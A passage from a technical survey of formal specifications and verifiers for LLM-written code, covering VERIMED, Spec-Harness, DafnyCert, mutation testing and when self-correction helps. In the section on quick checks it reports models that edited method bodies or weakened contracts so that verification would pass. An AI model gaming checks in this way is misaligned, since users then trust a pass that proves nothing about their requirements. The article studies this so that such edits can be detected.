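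1. A language model translates the requirement into logic five times, with enough randomness for the translations to vary.
2. For each pair of translations, an SMT solver looks for a machine state that the first allows and the second forbids, and then for one that the second allows and the first forbids. If it proves that neither exists, the translations are equivalent.
3. If they differ, the solver returns a value on which they disagree.
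4. The model uses these values to rewrite the English requirement.
5. The process repeats until all five translations are equivalent, and the user then reviews the new wording.

For the temperature t, the translations included these three:

- A: 33 < t < 40
- B: 33 ≤ t ≤ 40
- C: 33 < t ≤ 40

B allows every temperature that A allows, so a check in that direction finds no difference. The reverse check shows that B also allows 33°C and 40°C, which A excludes. A and C differ at 40°C, and B and C differ at 33°C. The model's new wording was "within 33 to 40°C inclusive".

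VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, and none after the rewriting. Some of the ambiguities were real faults in the document. One requirement set a limit of 0.2 mL of air in the blood line for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next set a limit of 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min", so both limits applied at exactly 200. The model put 200 in the lower range, which has the stricter limit. That may well be right, but it's a medical decision, and the user has to notice that a model made it.

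Another rewrite is more worrying because it removes an option. The original requirement has a pump deliver an anti-clotting drug "at the set rate or set volume", but the new version requires "exactly the set rate". All five translations then agreed, and the paper counts the ambiguity as resolved. In another case, "the blood pump cannot be started" became "cannot be started or kept running", which adds a duty to stop a pump that is already on. The paper also lists 14 different readings of the clotting requirement, more than five translations can produce, without explaining the number.

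Hall and Eiers acknowledge that their checks don't directly measure whether a translation matches the original intent. The method is still useful for drawing attention to the 12 requirements, and a user who compares the old and new wording could catch both changes.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Disagreement between models' programs is a good reason to recheck a requirement, but agreement is much less informative because models often make the same mistakes. The six models that misread the request to copy a file all made the same mistake, so comparing their programs would have revealed no ambiguity.

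Choosing the most common of several translations of a task into a formal specification can still select a faulty one. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to translate a task in which a program must return the last position where a number in a list is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 translations, only 5 were correct, while the most common version, which appeared 8 times, accepted −1 as the answer for every list.

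For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the correct answer is 1, counting positions from 0. The faulty specification accepts both 1 and −1, so it would pass a program that stops its search too early and returns −1. VERIMED would probably flag a task like this, because the translations differ. But it then rewrites the request until the translations match, and they could all match the faulty version.

Dai and colleagues try to make shared mistakes less likely by having the model write the specification separately in two formal languages, designed so that it can't reuse the same structure in both. They accept the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best alternative they tested, this method increased the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one benchmark and 42.9% on another. It makes agreement between the versions better evidence of correctness,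 but they still hold that only the user knows the intended meaning.

### Specifications that follow faulty code

A model that sees the code before it writes the specification can copy the code's mistakes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 903 faulty C programs that people wrote for programming contests. They gave three models each contest problem with a faulty program, didn't warn them that the program was wrong, and had them write contracts for Frama-C, a verifier for C programs. A faithful contract should make verification fail, since the program doesn't do what the problem requires.

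About a quarter of the 2,709 contracts were faithful. Another 185, only 7% of the total, passed verification on the faulty programs. These are the dangerous ones, because a user would see a pass. Of the 185, 111 followed what the program did, and the other 74 were too weak to exclude the fault. Most of the remaining contracts contained syntax errors, misstated the requirement or were too hard to classify.

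The breakdown is approximate because Wang and colleagues sorted the contracts automatically, by running them on up to 40 test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgement. They also switched off extended reasoning, which might have helped the models. On the other hand, contest problems tend to be more detailed and less ambiguous than ordinary software requirements.

The results for 500 correct programs show why pass rates can be misleading. When the models were given only the code, 22.7% of their contracts passed verification, compared with 18.5% when they were also given the requirement. One problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond shape that grows by one layer at each step. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, into the contract, and Frama-C proved it immediately. Given the requirement too, GPT-5.5 wrote a definition that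 builds the shape layer by layer, and Frama-C couldn't prove that this matched the formula. The copied contract passes, but it shows only that the program returns what its own formula gives.

One remedy is to write the preconditions and postconditions from the request alone, and use the code only for details that the proof needs, such as loop invariants. Wang and colleagues tried something close to this on faulty programs, and by itself it raised the number of faithful contracts only from 676 to 680. Adding several rounds of revision, guided by the verifier and a model acting as judge, raised the number to 799. For GPT-5.5, however, the revisions reduced it slightly, from 256 to 251. It therefore seems safer to settle the contract before a correction loop starts, and to change it only with the user's approval.

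### The value of a partial specification

An incomplete specification can still give failures that the user can trust. If the specification isn't over-strict, it accepts every program the user would accept, so U is contained in S. The user would therefore reject any program outside S. A pass doesn't guarantee that the user would accept the program, because S may also contain programs outside U. Such a specification suits a correction loop, which needs failures it can act on, as long as the verifier makes no mistakes.

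Councilman and colleagues tested specifications that deliberately left details open. Across 21 Ansible tasks, their verifier identified 92% of the incorrect programs and verified 83% of the correct ones. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed. That is a small share, but postconditions take little work to produce, and a team can add more where the software matters most.

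The benefit seems to depend on who writes the specification. Ma and colleagues had Claude write a formal specification for each task and verify its work against it. Claude solved between 83.8% and 85.6% of the tasks, depending on the verifier, compared with 85.0% without one. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the most common fault was covering only part of what the repair had to do. When given a correct specification, Claude solved about 95% of tasks.

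That 95% is probably more than an ordinary user could expect. The AI agents that wrote the supplied specifications could see the hidden tests and the project's own repair. The specifications also revealed which functions to change, and this alone raised the success rate to 88.2%. When Ma and colleagues supplied a specification in structured English instead, Claude passed the hidden tests on 97.8% of the tasks, but only 80.0% passed the check for differences from the project's repair. A specification seems to help most when it contains something the model didn't already know, so a few conditions from the user may help more than a long contract the model writes itself.

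The user can also review what the specification left open. For example, a program that downloads code with git might install git first or assume that it's already there. Councilman and colleagues propose listing such choices after a program passes verification, so that the user can approve or reject them. Their verifier can produce the list, but their evaluation skipped the user's review and accepted any program that met the specification.

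## Testing the specification before trusting it

Testing a specification means looking for wrong behaviour that it accepts and right behaviour that it rejects. Some tests take seconds and need only the specification and the code. Others need a verifier, a set of known answers or a deliberately broken program. The quick tests are worth running first because they catch a surprising number of useless specifications.

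### Quick checks

The simplest check is whether the specification has a postcondition. *Spec-Harness* examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods, all of which had passed a verifier, and found that 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition, including 1,888 with no annotations of any kind. The verifier accepted them because there was nothing to prove.

The next check is whether any input can satisfy the precondition. If a precondition requires a list to have more than five elements and fewer than three, no list qualifies. The verifier will then accept any postcondition, because no permitted input can violate it.

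This happens in practice with Houdini, an older tool that starts with a large set of template conditions and removes the ones that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition because the caller is responsible for meeting it, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. Houdini had the highest pass rate in the *Spec-Harness* study, 94.2% on one of its two benchmarks. But in 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input.

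*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) finds contradictory preconditions in Dafny by adding the line "assert false" at a point where Dafny already assumes the precondition. Dafny can prove "false" only from assumptions that contradict each other, so a successful proof reveals the fault. A failed proof is less informative because the solver may have missed the contradiction. Finding one real input that satisfies the precondition proves that it is not contradictory.

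Another useful check is whether the model changed the program. In the *Spec-Harness* study, 840 of the verified specifications (5.6%) came with altered code, and in 657 of those the model had edited the method body. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in C in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*. They asked three models to add the specifications needed to verify 303 functions, and the models changed what the code did in 246 of 2,727 outputs (9.0%). More than half of these contained compiler errors, which a user would notice. Most of the others had small edits that are much easier to miss, such as an added or deleted "if" statement.

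The models also weakened the contract in 116 outputs (4%). In all but two of these, the original description of the function's behaviour was in English. The 4% is approximate because the reviewers often disagreed about whether a formal contract matched an English description.

A text comparison will show any edits to the code or contract. Developers can also forbid these edits, but Fan and colleagues point out that some programs can't pass verification without changes to the code or a stronger contract. A reasonable compromise is to let the model add annotations freely and have a person approve any other change, especially during repair, when weakening the contract is an easy way to pass verification.

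### Checking a set of requirements

Requirements that make sense separately may conflict when combined. VERIMED, the system that Hall and Eiers used to find ambiguous requirements for a dialysis machine, also checks the whole set of requirements with an SMT solver. Most requirements have the form p ⇒ q, where p is a trigger and q is the required response. For example, p might be "the infused volume exceeds 400 mL" and q "the alarm is on". C is the set of background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative, and M is C together with all the requirements.

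| Check | What the solver tries to satisfy | Meaning if it is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | M | The requirements contradict each other |
| Vacuousness | C ∧ p | The trigger can never occur |
| Violatability | C ∧ p ∧ ¬q | The background facts already guarantee the requirement |
| Redundancy | C ∧ all other requirements ∧ p ∧ ¬q | The other requirements already guarantee it |

The 64 dialysis requirements were consistent, none was vacuous, and every one could be violated. Two were redundant. One of these requires the software to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the vein line falls below its lower limit during start-up. Another requirement says the pressure must stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit at all times. If that holds, the pressure never gets low enough to trigger the alarm.

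Deleting the alarm would be a mistake. The formal model assumes that the pressure can't fall, so a proof based on it would exclude the machine fault that the alarm is there to catch. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to look again.

Consistency was a poor test for wrong requirements. Hall and Eiers put a plausible fault into each of the 64 requirements, one at a time, and every altered set was still consistent. For example, one requirement calls for disconnection and an alarm when the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C, and they changed it to require the opposite. VERIMED detected 63 of the 64 faults, but only by comparing each altered requirement with the original, which a user who has only the faulty version cannot do.

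### Trying wrong programs

Another approach is mutation testing, which programmers originally used to judge test suites. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, such as < in place of ≤ or a missing statement. If a mutant fails verification, testers say that the specification killed it. A mutant that passes is still alive, and the specification may be too weak.

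*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives an example with the same fault as GPT-4's specification for the elements that two lists share. Neither specification requires those elements to be in the result. Deleting the "if" block that adds elements leaves a program that always returns an empty list, and Dafny still verifies it.

A surviving mutant does not always indicate a weak specification, because some changes don't affect what a program does. Someone therefore has to inspect the survivors. Amaral and colleagues ran their tool, which makes 40 kinds of change, on 794 Dafny programs from real projects. They examined 284 surviving mutants by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 57 mutants examined.

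IronSpec is a tool that changes the specification instead of the program. It makes the specification stricter and checks whether the original program still passes. If so, the program does more than its specification requires, and the developer may want to adopt the stricter version. IronSpec found two faults this way in 14 methods.

Carefully verified systems can also have weak specifications. IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny, had code that ensured a repeated request was carried out only once. Silva and colleagues report that other researchers disabled this protection with a small patch, and the system still passed verification because the specification had never required the protection.

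DafnyCert makes the search for wrong programs more reliable by looking for both a different program that meets the contract and an input on which it and the original give different results. One contract in its tests was for a function that counts the rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The contract's only postcondition required the result to be at least 0. DafnyCert replaced the whole function with "return 0", and Dafny verified the replacement. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original function returned 462 and the replacement returned 0.

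That evidence is easy to check, and it also makes a good question for the user, because a user who can't read a contract can still say whether adding no rungs to that ladder is acceptable.

DafnyCert can also prove that a contract allows only one result. It writes a small program that calls the function twice with the same input, then has Dafny try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny checks each call using only the function's contract, not its code, so the proof succeeds only if the contract fixes the result. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the postcondition "the result is at least as large as every element" would fail this test, because for [5, 3, 7] it allows one call to return 7 and the other 1,000.

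Let A(x) be the set of results that the contract allows for a permitted input x. Silva and colleagues call a contract strong if A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted x, and weak if it has more than one for some x. If A(x) is empty for some permitted x, the contract is infeasible because no program can meet it.

They applied this to 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 (85%) had weak contracts. Many of these were already labeled "weak", but the "strong" labels were unreliable. In VeriEquivBench, one of the two benchmarks, 70.2% of the contracts labeled strong in single-method files were weak. People make these mistakes too. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, reviewed an older set of expert-written reference specifications and found errors or ambiguities in 18% of them, on top of the 10% that an earlier study had found to be wrong.

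A contract that is weak in this sense isn't always bad. If the user doesn't care about the order of the shared elements, a contract that allows any order is fine, but DafnyCert would classify it as weak. A strong contract can also be wrong. If a function should return the largest number in a list but its contract requires the last one, the contract allows exactly one result for every list, and that result is often wrong.

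### Why a single score doesn't show what to repair

Mutation testing usually produces a score, which is the share of mutants that fail verification. *Spec-Harness* uses a small Java method called changeCase to show why this is hard to act on. The method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote this specification for it:

- Precondition: 'A' ≤ c ≤ 'z'
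- Postcondition: if 'a' ≤ c ≤ 'z', then 'A' ≤ result ≤ 'Z'

OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepts the specification even though it has two faults. The postcondition is too weak, because it allows any capital letter as the output for "a" and any character at all for "B". The precondition is too strict, because it allows only characters whose numeric codes lie in the range from "A" to "z". This excludes "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly.

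FormalBench, an earlier benchmark, would score this specification by making 33 mutants of the method. An empty specification scores 0.09, this one scores 0.36, and an exact one scores 0.94. These scores rank the specifications correctly, but a score of 0.36 doesn't show a model which condition to change or whether to make it stricter or looser.

Removing the precondition fixes one of the two faults completely but raises the score only from 0.36 to 0.39, a gain of one mutant. That mutant fails only because OpenJML can't prove a range check in the altered code, so the gain has nothing to do with the specification. The best possible score is 0.94 rather than 1 because two of the mutants behave exactly like the original, so a model trying to improve its score would have no sign that it had finished.

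### The four scores in Spec-Harness

Spec-Harness replaces the single score with four. It tests the specification, rather than the program, on known inputs and outputs. Let ψ be the precondition and φ the postcondition. A test pair (i, o) contains a valid input and its correct output. A wrong output for the same input is o′, and i′ is an input on which the method fails, for instance by crashing.

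| Score | What the verifier must prove | What to do if the score is low |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | ψ(i) ⇒ φ(i, o) | Correct the postcondition, which rejects right answers |
| Postcondition completeness | ψ(i) ∧ ¬φ(i, o′) | Strengthen the postcondition |
| Precondition correctness | ψ(i) | Weaken the precondition |
| Precondition completeness | ¬ψ(i′) | Strengthen the precondition |

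Each score is the number of checks with the desired result, divided by the number of checks the verifier could decide. The first formula includes ψ because a postcondition must hold only for inputs that the precondition permits.

To carry out a check, Spec-Harness replaces the method's body with a stub, a few lines that simply fix the input and the output. For a postcondition, the verifier then receives this Hoare triple:

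{true}  x := i; y := o  {ψ(x) ⇒ φ(x, y)}

For changeCase, one stub sets the input to "a" and the output to "A", and another sets them to "a" and "B". The verifier only has to check whether the specification allows each input-output pair, which is usually much easier than verifying the whole method again.

A failed proof could mean that the specification forbids the pair or that the verifier couldn't find a proof. Spec-Harness therefore attempts two proofs at once, one that the condition holds and one that it doesn't. If neither succeeds within 300 seconds, the check is undecided and doesn't count.

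The correct outputs come from running a reference program known to work. Spec-Harness uses five test pairs per method and makes up to five wrong outputs from each correct one, for example by adding 1 or 2 to a number. It keeps an invalid input only if the reference program fails on it.

Suppose the five tests for changeCase are a → A, m → M, B → b, + → + and ~ → ~, and the wrong outputs are the characters just before and just after each correct one. The scores would be:

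- Postcondition correctness: 5 out of 5. The specification accepts every correct output, although it accepts the last two only because its precondition excludes those inputs.
- Postcondition completeness: 1 out of 10. The only wrong output it rejects is "@" for the input "a", because "@" comes just before "A" and isn't a capital letter.
- Precondition correctness: 3 out of 5. It wrongly excludes "+" and "~".
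- Precondition completeness: undefined, because the method doesn't fail on any character.

The second and third scores show which two repairs the specification needs. Removing the precondition raises the third score to 5 out of 5 but leaves the second at 1 out of 10. Replacing the postcondition with an exact one then raises the second score to 10 out of 10. If the old precondition stayed, the exact postcondition would raise the second score to only 6 out of 10, because the specification would still ignore "+" and "~".

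### How the verified specifications scored

Two older tools and six language models with various prompts generated the 14,936 specifications for 782 Java methods. The researchers counted a specification as adequate if it scored at least 0.75 on both postcondition measures, and only 35.6% did. About a quarter scored zero automatically because they had no postcondition or came with changed code. Of the rest, a little under half were adequate.

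The specifications were more often too weak than wrong. While 65.2% scored at least 0.75 for correctness, only 40.1% did so for completeness. Almost a fifth accepted every correct output but rejected less than a quarter of the wrong ones. Houdini did worst, with at most 2% of its attempts adequate on either benchmark.

Most of the six models, including GPT-4o, were old by 2026, so current models might do better. But the standard for "adequate" was not very high, since a specification could allow a quarter of the wrong outputs and still qualify.

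Models have similar trouble with assertions inside a program. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) asked models to insert conditions at important points in correct programs. They then tested whether the conditions held in those programs (correctness) and failed in faulty versions (completeness). The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.63 for correctness and 0.26 for completeness. In a program that merges overlapping intervals, for example, "the number of intervals is at least 0" is always true, so it catches no faults. "The intervals don't overlap" is too strict before the merge, because the program hasn't removed the overlaps yet.

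### Giving the scores to coding agents

*Spec-Harness* next tested whether the four scores help a model write better specifications. The researchers used the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, and VeriAct, the last of which they built. Each agent worked on 120 methods from each of two benchmarks, once with only the verifier and once with the scores as well. The agents had ten tool calls per method in both cases. The researchers did the final marking with test pairs that the agents had never received feedback on.

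| Benchmark and agent | Adequate, without scores | Adequate, with scores | Verified, without scores | Verified, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGenBench, Claude Code | 52% | 62% | 86% | 74% |
| SpecGenBench, Codex | 60% | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| SpecGenBench, VeriAct | 57% | 63% | 90% | 88% |
| FormalBench-120, Claude Code | 23% | 28% | 68% | 45% |
| FormalBench-120, Codex | 25% | 41% | 74% | 69% |
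| FormalBench-120, VeriAct | 25% | 28% | 87% | 68% |

A specification had to pass verification to count as adequate. The share of adequate specifications rose in all six comparisons, but only three of the gains were statistically significant: Claude Code's on SpecGenBench and both of Codex's. VeriAct used the same model as Codex but gained much less, so the benefit seems to depend on how the agent uses the scores. Each agent attempted each method only once per condition, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret.

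Fewer specifications were verified because stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and every call used to get scores left one fewer for fixing the proof. In 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a specification that met the target scores but failed verification. A higher call limit might allow some of these to be verified. Even without one, stronger specifications are probably worth the drop in verification, because a user can see that verification has failed but can't easily see that a verified specification is nearly empty.

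### How well the scores match human judgement

Two PhD students with long experience with Java rated 100 of the verified specifications without knowing the scores. The verdict of "adequate" or "not adequate" matched the students' judgement for 67 of the 100.

Most of the mismatches came from preconditions that rejected valid inputs. The verdict uses only the two postcondition scores, so it can miss this fault, but the precondition correctness score is meant to detect it. Anyone using Spec-Harness should therefore check all four scores, not just the verdict.

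The single mutation score was available for only 55 of the 100 specifications, but on those it agreed more closely with the students' ratings of completeness than the Spec-Harness score did (a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.45). It may well be the better choice for ranking models. It is less useful for repair, since only 27% of the mutants counted as caught had failed because the postcondition ruled them out. Most of the others were timeouts or unrelated verification failures.

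Spec-Harness is also limited in practice because it needs a program that already works. When a model is writing a new program, there may not be one, so somebody has to supply the correct outputs. If the reference program has a bug, a specification that copies the bug will score well. The tool doesn't check what a method must leave unchanged or which errors it should report.

### A proof that never uses the specification

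Sometimes a good specification exists but the proof has nothing to do with it. Vempaty and colleagues describe pipelines that keep the specification and the program in separate files. The specification file might define a condition called MaxCorrect, which states exactly what the largest number in a list is. If the program's postcondition never mentions MaxCorrect, the verifier can accept the program without considering it. They propose three checks:

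1. Does the verifier accept the program?
2. Does at least one postcondition mention a condition or function from the specification file?
3. Does the specification match what the user asked for?

The second check only looks for names and takes less than a hundredth of a second per component. It passes when at least one of the program's postconditions contains a name that the specification file defines.

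Vempaty and colleagues tried this on an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny before converting it to Python. They reproduced the method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted ones passed the second check. Another 3.4% had a postcondition that didn't mention the specification, and the remaining 94.7% had no postcondition. On two other benchmarks, 2.7% and 2.3% passed the second check.

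The gap is very large, but it comes mostly from the prompt. The example program in the prompt had no postcondition, only a list of expected results, and the model copied that style. During verification, Dafny assumes that such results are correct, and it checks them only when the program runs. Most of the programs were good, and 92.6% passed HumanEval's basic tests, but their proofs established very little about their results.

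The second check also rejects some good specifications and accepts some bad ones. A postcondition such as "the result equals 2 × x" is meaningful, but it fails the check if it doesn't use a name from the specification file. Vempaty and colleagues note that a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is empty. Conversely, a program that mentions MaxCorrect passes even if MaxCorrect is defined as "the result is at least 0" or is always true.

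They tried the third check on their own system, VCG. VCG rejects any component that fails the second check, so all its verified programs mention their specifications. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. A bad specification is a likely cause, but some failures may have come from the conversion to Rust or from faulty tests.

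They also tested the specifications directly on the second benchmark with Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a small program and checks that the program accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones, much like the first two scores in Spec-Harness. Of the 1,316 programs that had passed both verification and the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed this test and a check of their preconditions. The other 781 gave the right answers on every hidden test, but their specifications failed at least one check.

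## Choosing the verifier

In a correction loop, the verdicts usually come from one of four sources:

| Source | Basis of the verdict | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A sound external checker | A fixed procedure, such as evaluating an expression or checking a proof | Accepts errors that the specification leaves out; some checkers also reject right answers that they can't prove |
| Tests the model writes or chooses | Real runs of the program, compared with results the model expects | Passes faulty programs because the tests miss the fault or repeat a misreading |
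| A second model | Another model's judgement | Makes both kinds of error, at rates that depend on the two models and the task |
| The same model | The model's judgement of its own answer | Accepts its own mistakes, or rejects right answers when asked to look again |

An external checker is the best choice when one exists, because bugs in checkers are rare compared with the errors of the other three kinds of verifier. When none exists, the choice matters more, because an unreliable verifier can make answers worse than they would be with no verifier.

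### How verifier errors change accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The verifier wrongly rejects 20% of the right answers (16 of them), and the model makes 30% of those wrong when it revises them, which loses 4.8 right answers. The verifier also correctly rejects half of the 20 wrong answers, and the model fixes 30% of those 10, which gains 3. The model ends up with 78.2 right answers, down from 80.

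To write this as a formula, let p be the share of answers that are right at first, and define four rates:

- r is the share of right answers that the verifier rejects.
- b is the share of those rejected right answers that the revision breaks.
- d is the share of wrong answers that the verifier detects.
- f is the share of those detected wrong answers that the revision fixes.

A right answer becomes wrong only if the verifier rejects it and the revision breaks it, which has probability r·b. A wrong answer becomes right only if the verifier detects it and the revision fixes it, which has probability d·f. Accuracy after one round is therefore:

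p′ = p(1 − r·b) + (1 − p)·d·f

With the numbers above, p′ = 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.782. A verifier that makes no mistakes has r = 0 and d = 1, which gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. The model failed to fix the remaining 14 answers, but the verifier will reject them again at the next check, so the user knows which ones are wrong.

Correction helps only if the gains, (1 − p)·d·f, exceed the losses, p·r·b. With the unreliable verifier in the example, that requires an initial accuracy below about 71%. The same verifier would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 62.4%. More accurate models need better verifiers because they have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

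In the formula, an answer is right if the user would accept it. An over-strict specification therefore raises r, and an incomplete one lowers d, even when the verifier applies the specification perfectly.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, provides real numbers for 29 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered a question and then reconsidered its answer without any new information. The results don't separate the verdict from the revision, so they give r·b and d·f as single rates. Two of Meta's Llama models make a useful comparison:

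| | Llama-3.1-8B, school maths problems | Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 230 of 1,319 (17.4%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89.3%) |
| Right answers broken (r·b) | 44 (19.1%) | 159 (5.4%) |
| Wrong answers fixed (d·f) | 381 (35.0%) | 122 (35.0%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. If the smaller model had started at 80% accuracy and changed answers at the same rates as before, revision would have lowered its accuracy by about 8 points.

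### Early evidence on self-correction

In 2023, several papers reported large gains from having models correct themselves. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of these gains to experiments that used the correct answers to decide when to stop correcting, which amounts to a verifier with r = 0 and d = 1. When the paper tested GPT-4 this way, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When GPT-4 had to judge its own answers, its score fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

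GPT-4 answered only 200 questions, so the first drop means eight fewer correct answers. Other drops were too large to explain by chance. For example, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them.

They also found that a poor first prompt can make self-correction look useful. An earlier study had reported that self-correction raised the score on one writing task from 44.0 to 67.0, but the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. With those instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

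On GSM8K, having several copies of a model criticise each other was less accurate than taking the most common of several independent answers. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote scored 88.2%.

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed this research in 2024 and found no reliable evidence that a model can correct itself through prompting alone on general tasks, though it can work when the answer splits into parts that are easy to check separately. Correction also worked when models had reliable outside feedback or large-scale training for it. They concluded that the main difficulty is producing the feedback. This fits the formula, since a model that knows how to fix an answer gains nothing if it can't tell which answers need fixing.

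*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* tested GPT-4 as a verifier. GPT-4 rejected 20.7% of valid solutions to the Game of 24 and 15.5% of valid plans in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. It rejected 97.1% of valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with the names disguised, and almost as large a share of valid graph colourings. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and then marked it wrong.

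Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. GPT-4's verdicts on Mystery Blocksworld plans were right 79.6% of the time, but a verifier that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%, because 397 of the 500 plans were invalid.

Self-correction helped in ordinary Blocksworld, raising the success rate from 40% to 55%, because many of GPT-4's initial plans were wrong and it rejected fairly few valid ones. A sound checker whose only feedback was "right" or "wrong" raised the rate to 60%.

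### Newer models and learned gates

Zhang's results are less one-sided. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Losses were most common on the reading questions, where 20 of 28 models did worse.

Some of the gains probably have the same explanation as those in the writing task. Llama-3.1-8B's initial 17.4% is a very low score for school maths, so the first prompt may have given the model too little room to work out the answer. The second prompt would then have given it another chance to do so, which is different from spotting a mistake.

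The wording of the second prompt also matters. Zhang tried five versions with 11 models on the reading questions, and all five lowered the average score. A neutral request to double-check did the least damage, while prompts that pushed the model to change its answer broke more answers than they fixed. One version of the model OLMo, told to keep its answer unless it found a definite contradiction, broke none of its 533 right answers and fixed none of its 786 wrong ones. A verifier this cautious does no harm, but the user pays for a second response that is no more accurate than the first.

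Zhang also tested learned gates. A gate is a small classifier that looks at the first answer, including how confident the model was, and decides whether to ask for a revision. It learns from questions with known answers. There are two simple policies to compare it with, keeping every first answer and revising every one:

| Model and task | Keep all | Revise all | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading questions | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
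| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, cause and correlation | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

In the first row, the gate kept useful revisions and blocked many harmful ones. In the second, almost all of the 26-point improvement over the first answers came from revision, so comparing the gated results only with the first answers would give the gate too much credit. In the third, the gate blocked a gain of nearly 28 points.

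Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every gate was tested on questions outside its training data. Even the best recorded policy for each model and task did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 cases. The study also excludes the leading commercial models. It makes a reasonable case for trying a gate if you have plenty of labelled examples, but you would still need to test it against both simple policies.

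### Using a different model

A second model doesn't share all of the first one's habits, so it may notice different mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They compared how models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from different families.

Their main measure is verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. It estimates the benefit of resampling until the verifier accepts something. In the notation above, the accuracy of the accepted answers is:

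p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

With p = 0.8, r = 0.2 and d = 0.5, this is 0.64 / 0.74, or 86.5%. The verifier gain is 6.5 points, although the same verifier lost 1.8 points when the model revised its answers. Wrongly rejecting a right answer does less damage under resampling because a fresh attempt is probably right too. The gain is positive whenever the verifier rejects a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, which is a much easier condition to meet than the one for revision. The estimate treats all questions as equally hard, but a wrong answer often means that the question is difficult, and fresh attempts at it will fail more often.

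Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from using a verifier from another family. A verifier was more likely to accept another model's mistakes when the two models' solutions were more alike. Stronger models were not better at checking themselves. Training for reasoning made the Qwen models better at judging other families' answers but more likely to accept their own wrong ones.

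One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work before they answer, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude test, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything, but the difference is very large.

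The gains from verifiers also depended on the task, and were larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school maths than on factual questions. You can check a completed Sudoku without being able to solve it, but checking a fact takes the same knowledge as supplying it. This complicates the choice of verifier, because puzzles and arithmetic are also the tasks that an ordinary program can check.

### Correcting a biased judge

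If a model judge is too strict, telling it so may help. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade individual steps in maths solutions as sound or unsound and compared its grades with those of human experts. GPT-5-mini approved 7.8 percentage points fewer steps than the experts. It was strictest near the end of a solution, where it approved 59.9% of steps and the experts approved 92.1%.

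The correction has four stages:

1. Compare the judge with experts on a sample of steps, and stop if the difference is small or could be due to chance.
2. Describe the bias to the judge in plain English, for example that it underrates computation steps by 14.8 points.
3. Have the judge grade new steps with this description in its prompt.
4. Check the new grades against a fresh expert sample, and go back to the old ones if the gap hasn't narrowed.

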